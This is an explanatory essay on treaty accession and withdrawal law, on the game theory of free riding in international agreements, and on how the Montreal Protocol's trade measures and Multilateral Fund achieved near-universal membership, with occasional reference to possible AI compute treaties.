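# Accession to multilateral technology agreements and the incentive to stay outside

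## How a state joins a treaty it did not sign

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states that binds them under international law. Governments have used such treaties to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, ban chemical weapons, limit the spread of nuclear weapons and help police forces gather evidence from computers abroad. A limited group of states usually negotiates the text, but most treaties let other states join later. Lawyers call this accession, and it binds a state in one step, without the state having signed first.

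No state has to join a treaty. A government may decide that it does better outside, where it can keep making the restricted product while members give up the benefits of making it. This problem is most serious for a technology that one capable state could develop alone, which makes it a concern for proposals to restrict AI research by treaty. The law of treaties determines what a state owes while it stays outside and what it must accept to join.

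### From outsider to party

Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. It defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a "third State", or outsider, including a state that has signed the treaty but taken no further step.

Signature alone rarely binds a state to a modern multilateral treaty. The usual form is what *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, calls "simple signature", by which a state signals that it intends to consent later. Its one immediate duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, is to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A letter is enough to end this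 duty, and the United States and Israel each sent one about the International Criminal Court.

A signatory becomes bound when it ratifies the treaty, formally confirming its consent. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification but needs no earlier signature, so it suits a state that missed the deadline for signing or could not sign for domestic reasons. However, general international law gives no state a right to accede. Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can accede only if the treaty allows it, the negotiating states otherwise agreed to allow it, or all the parties agree afterwards.

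The state then submits a formal document, called an instrument of accession, to the government or organisation that keeps the treaty, known as the depositary. The depositary checks the document's form and informs the other states. According to the Peace Palace Library's *United Nations Treaty Collection*, the UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 560 treaties. If an instrument arrives before the treaty permits accession, the Secretary-General holds it and does not count it towards the number of members the treaty needs to take effect.

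A treaty enters into force once as a whole and then separately for each state that joins later. Under the default rule in Article 24, it binds a new party from the day that state consents, but drafters often add a delay. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a state becomes a party on the ninetieth day after it deposits its instrument. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the text of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has no such delay.

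Papua New Guinea recently went through the whole sequence with the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, which it had no part in writing. Parties to the convention outlaw a common list of computer crimes and help one another obtain electronic evidence. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, runs it. In January 2024 there was unrest in Papua New Guinea, made worse by false information on social media, and the cabinet ordered officials to get the country into a cybercrime convention. The State Solicitor cleared accession on 30 January, and the government wrote to the Council of Europe in June to ask for an invitation, according to Papua New Guinea's Department of Information and Communications Technology (2024). The invitation came on 9 October and is valid for five years, as the Council of Europe announced in *Kenya, Malawi and Papua New Guinea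 invited to accede to the Convention* (2024). In December a delegation from Papua New Guinea attended the committee of the parties for the first time, as an observer.

The domestic steps took another year and a half. Papua New Guinea deposited its instrument on 6 May 2026, and the convention took effect for it on 1 September, the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The Council of Europe, in *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), counted it as a party from the day of deposit. Strictly, it was only a "contracting State" until September, meaning that it had consented to the treaty but the treaty was not yet in force for it. Papua New Guinea still had much to do. Its Ministry of Information and Communications Technology, in *Papua New Guinea Accedes to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), listed better cybercrime laws, a contact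 point that answers foreign requests around the clock, and training for police and judges.

### Leaving again

A state risks less by joining a treaty it can later leave. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have endangered the country's supreme interests. The Montreal Protocol is harder to leave because a party must have carried its first obligations for four years and then give a year's notice.

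If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In 1997, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that the drafters had deliberately left one out, and that North Korea could withdraw only if every other party agreed.

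In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used to train a model. He recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up. This is short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods he uses for comparison. He also suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties could count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which Article 62 accepts as a ground for leaving. This looks doubtful, because Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting such an agreement today would foresee this one. The rules on breach would not help either, because an outsider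 cannot breach a treaty it never joined. Parties that fear a rival outside the treaty therefore need an exit clause in the text.

Withdrawal frees a state from the treaty only from the date the withdrawal takes effect. The remaining parties stay bound to one another, even if their number drops below the minimum that was needed to bring the treaty into force.

### Four kinds of entry clause

The broadest accession clause lets any state join. Under Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that did not sign before the treaty took effect "may accede to it at any time". Article XX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Article XX Accession*, has nearly the same wording. Drafters choose this clause when they want universal membership, but it gives existing parties no say over who joins, so they lose a chance to bargain. Because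 the clause sets no deadline, a state can wait without losing its right to join.

The Secretary-General declines to decide what counts as a state. Since 1973 he has followed the General Assembly on this question, so he accepts no instruments from Taiwan. That would be a practical gap in a treaty about computer chips, since Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced ones. During the Cold War, the disputes over statehood concerned East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam. Drafters avoided them with the "Vienna formula", which admits members of the United Nations and its specialised agencies, parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice, and any other state the Assembly invites.

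Other treaties attach conditions to accession. Governments could accede to the International Sugar Agreement of 1992 "upon conditions established by the council" of existing members, which included how many votes the newcomer would have. Sometimes the treaty itself sets the same condition for every state. A state joining the 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons must accept at least two of its protocols, and only parties to the 1992 climate convention could join the Kyoto Protocol. A fixed condition prevents a newcomer from becoming a member without accepting the obligations. Conditions set case by case let members adapt the terms to the applicant, but they require a new negotiation each time, which may deter a state that is already hesitant.

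Accession to the Budapest Convention is by invitation. Under Article 37, set out in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime of 23 November 2001* (2022), the organisation's Committee of Ministers can invite a state only "after consulting with and obtaining the unanimous consent of the Contracting States", so any one party can block a candidate. The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a leaflet for prospective members, describes the treaty as open to any country, though in practice a candidate should first have at least a draft law that matches the convention. Parties hand each other evidence about their own residents, so they have good reason to check a newcomer's laws beforehand. Export-control groups, in which supplier states coordinate what they refuse to sell, also admit members by consent.

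The Budapest Convention's invitation rule delays accession and may encourage a rival treaty. Russia sponsored a UN resolution to start work on an alternative cybercrime treaty, and EU Cyber Direct records that Canada voted against the resolution and then took an active part in the drafting. States began signing the resulting treaty on 25 October 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The invitation rule may not explain why Russia sought an alternative, because Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 and could have signed the Budapest Convention without an invitation.

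Last, a treaty may be closed, meaning that it has no accession clause and an outsider can join only if, in the words of Article 15, "all the parties have subsequently agreed". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers capped their fleets of battleships, was closed. This form suits a bargain whose numerical limits depend on exactly which states take part, but it does not restrain an outside power that starts to build.

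### The text a latecomer accepts

A newcomer normally accepts the treaty's existing text. The existing parties consented to that text, often after a vote in parliament, and would have to consent again to any change made for the newcomer. Under Article 17 of the Montreal Protocol, a state that joins late must also "fulfil forthwith the sum of the obligations" that by then apply to the original parties. An industrial country that joined in 1997 would therefore have had to stop consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, at once, except for uses the parties had agreed were essential. Without this rule, a state could have gained extra years of production by delaying accession. Developing countries have a separate, slower timetable.

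A state joining a treaty can make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. When a state makes one, the other parties are released from the provision to the same extent in their dealings with that state. According to the United Nations handbook, reservations can bring in states that would otherwise stay away. But drafters of environmental treaties often ban them, and the Montreal Protocol allows none. When every party's cut in pollution matters, exempting one state comes close to leaving it outside the treaty while still letting it attend the meetings.

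Amendments often add to a latecomer's obligations. Unless it declares otherwise, a state that joins after an amendment takes effect joins the amended treaty, but the old version governs its relations with any party that never accepted the change. A state that joins the Montreal Protocol also agrees in advance to stricter production limits that the parties may adopt later. Adopting them takes a two-thirds vote, including separate majorities of developing and other countries, and the decision binds even those that voted against it.

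Sometimes, though, the parties change a treaty to suit states that have stayed out. Industrial countries objected to the seabed mining rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and most of them were not going to join. In 1990 the Secretary-General opened informal talks to meet their concerns. These led in July 1994 to a further agreement on mining that states must read together with the convention as a single instrument. The convention entered into force that November. These countries won changes by staying out because the treaty would have had little effect without them, whereas Papua New Guinea could not have got the Budapest Convention changed in the same way.

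### What an outsider owes, and what it gets anyway

Until a state joins a treaty, it owes the parties almost nothing. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty gives an outsider neither duties nor rights unless the outsider agrees to them. An obligation arises only if the parties intend it and the outsider accepts it expressly and in writing (Article 35), but if the parties intend to give outsiders a right, the outsiders are presumed to agree (Article 36). Under Article 37, the parties cannot change an outsider's obligation without its consent, unless they had agreed otherwise, and they cannot take back a right that they meant to be irrevocable. A treaty rule can bind outsiders who have not consented to the treaty only if it becomes customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states generally do and accept as binding (Article 38).

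Outsiders enjoy many benefits without having a legal right to them. Some of these are public goods, meaning that no one can keep others from enjoying them and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. A street lamp is a public good because it lights the pavement for everyone who passes. The ozone layer is another, since it screens out ultraviolet radiation over every country, whether or not that country has joined the Montreal Protocol. A free rider enjoys such a benefit but leaves others to pay for it, like a household that walks home by the lamp's light but won't contribute to its cost. A state free rides if it stays outside the Protocol and keeps using CFCs while other countries pay to repair the ozone layer.

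An excludable benefit is one that its providers can withhold. Parties to the Budapest Convention, for example, can keep their fastest procedures for sharing evidence to themselves. But any state can use the convention's text as a model law. By December 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, 164 states had drawn on it for their own legislation, about twice as many as have joined. Those that copied it and stayed out are hardly free riders, since they bear the cost of their own laws and the parties lose nothing. They do miss the cooperation, a seat on the committee and priority for technical aid.

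Aid and cooperation were a large part of what Papua New Guinea said it wanted, and its minister urged officials to start using the funds and training at once. This makes its accession easy to explain. If the treaty had offered only a public good, the country would already have had nearly all of the benefit without joining. Accession would have added only the obligations and whatever small improvement its own restraint could make.

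## Why a state can do better outside a treaty than inside it

Economists model the choice between joining a treaty and free riding on it as a participation game, in which governments first decide whether to join and then how much to do. The model predicts that a demanding treaty will attract few parties, and economists can use it to calculate how large a penalty or reward would change that.

### The participation game

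The model comes from research on price cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel. The cartel firms produce less to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price, so each earns more than a member does. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, where the promoter can expect each firm to offer "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

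A cartel can still hold together, because a firm that leaves lowers the price for every firm, including itself. D’Aspremont and colleagues set two conditions for stability. When a cartel has k members, each member earns P(k) and each outsider earns O(k). The cartel is internally stable if P(k) is at least O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving. It is externally stable if O(k) is at least P(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining. When the number of firms is finite, a stable cartel always exists, because firms can be added to a cartel of one until the next firm would not gain by joining. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because one departure doesn't change the price. In d’Aspremont and colleagues’ worked example with four or more firms, the only stable size was three.

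Ten years later, economists applied these conditions to states. The parties to a treaty choose the efforts that maximise their joint payoff, and each outsider maximises its own. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating states. Because no third party can enforce a treaty, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) asked which agreements states would honour out of self-interest.

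The standard model makes some strong assumptions, which Finus (2008) lists in his survey, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*. States decide once, all at the same time, whether to join a single treaty open to everyone. Each government acts for its country as a whole, with no lobbies or elections. A state that joins is assumed to comply, so the model covers the temptation to stay out but not the temptation to join and cheat.

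### Ten identical states

Suppose ten identical states share an environmental problem. Each chooses an effort q, such as the amount of pollution it removes. Every state gains 1 for each unit of the total effort Q, whoever supplies it, and loses q²/2 from its own effort, so its payoff is Q − q²/2. Each further unit of effort adds more to this loss than the one before.

Without a treaty, each state adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals the benefit of 1 it receives, which happens at q = 1. Total effort is 10, and each state's payoff is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten join a treaty and maximise their joint payoff, they count the benefit of each unit to all ten, which is 10, so each state raises its effort to 10. Total effort is then 100, and each state's payoff is 100 − 50 = 50.

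If one state leaves, the nine remaining parties count only the gains to nine states and lower their efforts to 9 each, while the leaver goes back to 1. Total effort falls to 82. Each remaining party's payoff falls from 50 to 82 − 40.5 = 41.5, while the leaver's rises from 50 to 82 − 0.5 = 81.5.

With k parties, each party's effort is k and total effort is k² + 10 − k. A party's payoff is k²/2 − k + 10, and an outsider's is k² − k + 9.5.

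| Parties | Total effort | Payoff of each party | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 22 | 39.5 |
| 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

To test whether a treaty is stable, compare a party's payoff with the outsider's payoff one row higher. A party to a treaty of four has 14 and would have 15.5 if it left, so it leaves. A party to a treaty of three has 11.5 and would have 11.5 outside, so it has no reason to go. In general, leaving a treaty of k parties gains a state (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which is positive for every size above three. Three is therefore the largest stable coalition. (Because of the tie, a treaty of two also passes the test.)

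A treaty of three states raises the ten states' combined payoff only from 95 to 143, although 500 was possible. The formula for the gain from leaving does not include the total number of states, so the limit would still be three if there were a hundred states, and the treaty would then capture only about 0.1 per cent of the possible gain. Barrett likewise found that agreements can do little to improve on the outcome without a treaty when many countries share the resource.

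In this example, greater danger does not lead more states to cooperate. If each unit of effort were worth 2 to every state instead of 1, all the payoffs would quadruple, including the gain from leaving, and the largest stable coalition would still be three. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) reports a worse result in a model with climate tipping, an abrupt shift in the climate, where the threat of tipping strengthened free riding and made coalitions smaller.

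### The price of keeping everyone in

A state that leaves the full treaty of ten gains 81.5 − 50 = 31.5. If it also loses at least that much by staying outside, full membership is stable. The loss can come from a penalty, such as a trade ban, or from giving up a benefit that only parties receive. A loss of 4 is enough to hold a treaty of five together, and a loss of 12 is enough for seven. The required loss rises roughly with the square of the membership, so each added state raises it by more than the one before. For all ten, it is more than three times what each state received without a treaty.

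*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* compared incentives inside a coalition with sanctions on outsiders and found that the two sustained coalitions of similar size. The incentives produced higher total payoffs, while the sanctions produced larger cuts in emissions. But a state that bans trade with an outsider loses that trade too, so it may decide not to impose the ban. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. The ozone treaty is the main case in which the threat of trade restrictions seems to have worked.

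A cost of leaving a treaty is different from a cost of staying out. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models states that join or leave one at a time, with probabilities that depend on how much each would gain. In its example, pollution harms three of the four countries. With no exit cost, the process always ends in a coalition of two. The paper then adds a cost for any country that leaves, to represent damage to its reputation. Once this cost reaches 1.424, the amount the unharmed country would gain by quitting, no country wants to leave any coalition and the treaty of all four becomes stable.

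However, the two-country treaties also stayed stable, because an exit charge does not affect a state that never joined. Under the model's step-by-step rules, the process led to a treaty of all four countries only if the unharmed one moved first, which had a probability of 0.19. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose this path, since the three harmed countries do better on it and the fourth does no worse. That may be too hopeful, because the country with the least interest in the treaty would have to start it. Similarly, in the ten-state example, an exit charge of 31.5 would preserve a full treaty but would not persuade a fourth state to join a treaty of three. A penalty on outsiders of slightly more than 31.5 would bring in every state, however many had joined at the start.

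### Payments, threats and foresight

The parties could also pay outsiders to join. Suppose three parties want a fourth. The fourth state gets 15.5 outside and would get 14 inside, so it needs a payment of 1.5 to be no worse off. Each of the three gains 2.5 if it joins, so each can afford to pay 0.5. But that leaves each of them with 13.5, and any one of them would get 15.5 if it left while the other three stayed. Each of the four needs at least 15.5 to stay, or 62 in total, but together they earn only 56, so no way of dividing the money keeps them all in.

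This is why Carraro and Siniscalco concluded that payments can enlarge a coalition only with some form of commitment. If five of the ten states could bind themselves never to leave, they could pay the other five 31.5 each to join and reach full membership. The committed states would then have 18.5 each, barely more than the 17.5 they would have in a treaty of five, while the states they paid would have 81.5 each. A parliament would be very unlikely to approve this, and most treaties have a clause that lets members leave.

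Some economists reach a much more optimistic conclusion from almost the same model. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted the "small stable coalitions" thesis of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco with a "grand stable coalition" thesis that all countries can agree. The main difference is how the other states respond when one leaves. In the optimistic models, the treaty then collapses and everyone goes back to acting alone. In the ten-state example, the leaver would get 9.5 instead of 81.5, so no one would leave.

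The nine remaining parties would punish themselves by carrying out the threat. Each gets 41.5 if they keep cooperating and 9.5 if they stop, so a state thinking of leaving has little reason to believe them. The law of treaties does not carry out the threat for them either, since one state's withdrawal does not release the rest from their obligations. Finus objects that a theory with such a strong built-in punishment cannot explain why global environmental cooperation is so difficult. This seems right, although a high entry-into-force threshold can make the threat more believable before the treaty takes effect.

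Repeated dealings do not remove the problem either, although they let states respond to a defection by doing less in later years. Barrett's second model allowed for such responses, but only if they were "renegotiation-proof", meaning that the states would not agree to drop the punishment when the time came to apply it, and he reached the same conclusion. Some later work is more encouraging. In a model by Karp and Sakamoto that Grabisch and colleagues review, an effective agreement can emerge when countries cannot make long-term commitments but can talk to one another and form beliefs about what would happen if they reopened negotiations.

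Foresight helps more. The standard test assumes that a state looks only one step ahead. A party to a treaty of five expects 21.5 if it leaves, because four parties would remain. But a treaty of four is unstable, so another party would leave and the first leaver would get 15.5, less than the 17.5 it had as a party. If states reason this way, a treaty of five holds. So does a treaty of eight, because one departure would lead to others until five parties remained, and the first leaver would get 29.5 instead of 34. A treaty of ten still fails, because the departures would stop at eight and the first leaver would get 65.5. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, who developed this approach, placed it between the assumption that the treaty survives a departure intact and the assumption that it collapses completely. The approach assumes that governments can predict one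 another's exits rather well.

### Unequal states and leakage

States differ widely in how much they stand to gain and how much their efforts cost. These differences can make larger coalitions possible, as Barrett and the economist Matthew McGinty found. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) extends their work to space debris. But the additional members may add little. Grabisch and colleagues describe a study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good, so the treaty gained parties without cutting emissions by much. In Grabisch and colleagues' own model, a country that pollution does not harm never gains by joining an existing coalition unless it is offered something else. Differences between states probably help most where the states that care a great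 deal are also rich enough to pay the others.

In the ten-state example, outsiders keep their effort at 1 whatever the parties do. Elsewhere, they may respond to the parties' restraint by doing less themselves (leakage), because a little more pollution does less harm when the total is lower. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that this strengthens the incentive to free ride. In the four-country example of Grabisch and colleagues, countries 1 and 2 cut their emissions by about 1.31 units when they form a coalition, and country 3, which is outside, raises its own by 0.06, offsetting only about a twentieth of the cut. Leakage can be much larger if factories move to the outsider or customers switch to its products.

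### Broad treaties and demanding treaties

Real treaties often have many more parties than the predicted three. Nearly every state has joined the ozone treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Budapest Convention has 82 parties. One reason is that many treaties, including the Budapest Convention, offer excludable benefits. Another is that many treaties require very little. Finus points out that almost all countries signed the 1992 climate convention, which contained no specific obligations to cut emissions. Five years later, only 38 accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol, and many of those seemed unlikely to meet them.

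In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compared states' high rate of compliance with treaties to a school orchestra making few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. Judging a treaty requires knowing its depth, which they defined as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and deter cheating by threatening to suspend the deal. Suspending it for two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

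If deep treaties are hard to enforce, one answer is to leave out the states most likely to cheat. Deeper treaties would then have fewer members. In 1996, Downs and colleagues asked whether this trade-off was real and answered "We do not know". Two years later, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued for starting with a small membership and expanding it over time. Suppose eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on a single limit for everybody. If all eleven take part, the sixth state's preference wins. If only the five most willing take part, the third state's preference wins, and the limit is stricter. The other states can join later, once they are willing to accept that limit.

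Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the result depends on giving every member the same limit. If a reluctant state can have a looser limit of its own, the keen states have no reason to relax theirs when it joins. In his numerical example, four keen states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth state would emit 2. A treaty among the four leaves total pollution at 3.47, while a treaty among all five reduces it to 2.18. In the larger treaty, the fifth state emits 1.34 and the four keen states emit a combined 0.84, down from 1.47 in the smaller one. They cut more because the fifth state cuts its emissions in return.

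Gilligan's argument fits the ozone treaty, which gave developing countries a slower timetable. It also explains why the European Union worried about admitting less committed members to its single currency, where one monetary policy has to serve them all. But his model assumes that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round. He acknowledges this limitation, which is serious here because it removes the option of staying out while the others go ahead. In his example, the fifth state would be better off excluded. He shows that reluctant states need not weaken a treaty, but he does not show that they would join it.

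In the participation game, the trade-off returns because states are more tempted to leave a treaty that requires more effort. Suppose the ten states agree on an effort of 3 each instead of 10, and each remaining party lowers its effort by two ninths of a unit for every state that leaves. Each state has 25.5 if all ten stay, and a state that left would also have 25.5, so none gains by leaving. This modest treaty yields 255 in total, compared with 143 from a demanding treaty of three states and 500 from full effort by all ten. The broad and shallow treaty is the better choice here, but that would change if small efforts were useless, for instance if the danger disappeared only when states stopped an activity almost completely.

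Research on actual agreements hasn't settled the dispute. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the supposed dilemma too simple, because an agreement can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. For trade, Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a large and varied group of states faces the trade-off in its first agreement, but expect it not to in later ones. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (2022) models parties that cooperate only partly, and finds that a coalition can start small and grow large, although broad, shallow agreements are short-lived in the model.

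### Total, best and weakest effort

So far every unit of effort has counted the same, whoever supplied it. This is roughly true of climate change, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, distinguished public goods that depend on such "aggregate efforts" from those that depend on the single best effort or on the state that contributes least. The examples in the Carnegie Council's summary of his talk on the subject, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), include deflecting asteroids and eradicating polio.

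Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful mission. A capable state that would otherwise be hit has every reason to launch it alone, even if others free ride. The problem arises when the danger is less pressing and each capable state waits for another to act. If the ten states each gain 1 for every unit of the largest single effort, a state acting for itself stops at 1 unit. Together they would want that state to supply 10 units, at a cost of 50 that it would not bear alone. A treaty for this kind of good mainly has to divide the cost, and it needs only one state able to do the work.

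Eradicating polio depends on the weakest effort, because the virus can spread again from the last country that harbours it. Suppose that each of the ten states gains 10 for every unit of the smallest effort among them. If the other nine supply 10 units each, the tenth does best to supply 10 as well, because supplying less would reduce everyone's gain, including its own. Each state ends up with 50, as in the full treaty, but none gains by leaving, so no penalty is needed. Each state must still be confident in the others, because if it expects one of them to supply only 2 units, anything it supplies beyond 2 is wasted.

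One state can undo such a treaty. If a single state cannot or will not supply more than 1 unit, the nine others each get 10 − 50 = −40 if they continue at full effort, so their best response is to drop to 1 as well, which returns everyone to 9.5. Under a total-effort treaty, the nine would still have had 41.5 each without the tenth. A ban on a technology that any one capable state could develop alone also depends on the weakest effort, but it is harder to maintain because the state that breaks the ban may expect to profit.

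## How the ozone treaty brought in nearly every state

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, showed that CFCs could reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. At the time, manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. Governments agreed on a general convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it did not limit any chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect on 1 January 1989.

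The treaty's first version required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze those of three halons, chemicals used to put out fires. Industrial countries soon agreed to give up CFCs almost completely by the end of 1995. The participation game predicts that such a demanding treaty will attract few members, yet every state eventually joined. The drafters had included trade bans against outsiders and extra time for developing countries to comply, and in 1990 the parties added financial aid for those countries.

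### Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

The trade bans are in Article 4. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, reproduces the 1987 version in *Article 4*. The first paragraph of that version required every party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states outside the treaty within a year of the Protocol taking effect, which meant by January 1990.

Paragraph 2 banned exports to outsiders from 1993, but only by developing countries that were parties. Industrial countries could go on selling, but they could no longer subtract these exports when calculating their consumption, which the Protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that was already at its limit and sold 100 tonnes to an outsider therefore had to use 100 tonnes less at home. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997),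 this accounting rule was meant to make exporters press their customers to join. Amendments agreed in 1990 and 1992 then banned all parties from exporting to outsiders.

Paragraph 3 extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals. The parties drew up a list of six groups: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are foam ingredients. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to stop these imports. The parties never made lists for the chemicals they added to the treaty later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals themselves were due to be phased out before a product ban could start.

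Under paragraph 4, the parties had to decide whether they could also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Such a ban could have covered many goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. In 1993 a panel of experts advised against it because tests for residues would have been very expensive where they were possible at all. CFCs used to clean electronic parts, for example, left no detectable trace. The parties took this advice and have never used the option, although it is still in the treaty.

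The next three paragraphs cover technology. Parties must discourage exports to outsiders of technology for making or using the chemicals, and must not offer new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help an outsider produce them. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing alternatives, is exempt.

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets the parties allow trade with an outsider if they find it "in full compliance" with the limits and with that article, and if it has sent in the data to prove it. To qualify, an outsider must therefore apply the trade bans to other outsiders. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that the treaty's compliance committee had considered data from 22 outsiders and accepted 13.

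Paragraph 9, added later, covers states that join the Protocol but not its amendments. In the current text, published by the Ozone Secretariat, a state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. The parties can therefore use the same trade bans to encourage states to join each amendment that adds a chemical.

### Why moving a factory no longer paid

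Without these rules, a company could have moved its CFC plant to a state outside the treaty and shipped the chemicals back to its old customers. The import ban on chemicals prevented this. The product list stopped the company from putting its CFCs into refrigerators or other main goods and exporting those to members instead. The rules on technology and credit made the new plant harder to build. The company could still sell to its host country and other outsiders, but that market shrank whenever another state joined. By 1997, according to the OECD, only 24 states remained outside, with about 120 million people in total.

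This growth in the penalty mattered because, in the participation game, each additional member raises the penalty needed to keep everyone in. The bans were also fairly credible, because a party that was already giving up CFCs lost little by refusing foreign ones, and its companies were glad to be rid of cheap competition. The parties dropped the ban on everything made with CFCs, which would have cost importing countries far more.

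The OECD found very few documented cases of companies moving production to escape the treaty. However, companies could also find looser limits in countries that had joined it. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) describes chemical companies from industrial countries that set up joint ventures in developing countries. The trade bans did not prevent this, because the developing countries were parties to the treaty and could still make CFCs legally.

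Negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the bans. Some remembered them mainly as a way to get as many states as possible to join. Others said the bans were meant to stop industries from moving to states outside the treaty, and that wider membership was a side effect. The exemption in paragraph 8 fits the second account better, because negotiators who wanted only to recruit members would have had no reason to exempt states that complied without joining. But either aim would have led to much the same bans, since industries can move outside the treaty only while some states stay out.

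### Extra time and a fund

Article 5 gave developing countries ten more years to meet each limit, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year. In the meantime they could increase their use up to that level. Industrial countries could also exceed their own production limits by up to 15 per cent to supply developing countries, so that those countries would have less reason to build new factories.

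Few developing countries accepted this offer. Before the parties met in London in 1990, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only large CFC users among them that had joined. The rest had done little to cause the problem, and they expected to need many refrigerators. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-toxic. The Protocol acknowledged that poorer countries would need help to replace them, but it did not specify how much or who would pay.

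At the London meeting the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense they bear because of the treaty. The United States had at first opposed a fund because it feared a precedent for other environmental treaties. The budget for 1991–93 was $160 million, and the parties set aside a further $80 million to cover the accession of China and India. Even the full $240 million was small compared with the industry's sales, as American companies alone had been selling more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year.

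Developing countries also got a say in how the Fund spent its money. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. It tries to decide by consensus, and a vote needs a majority in both groups. DeSombre thinks this helped persuade each side that the other could not control the Fund.

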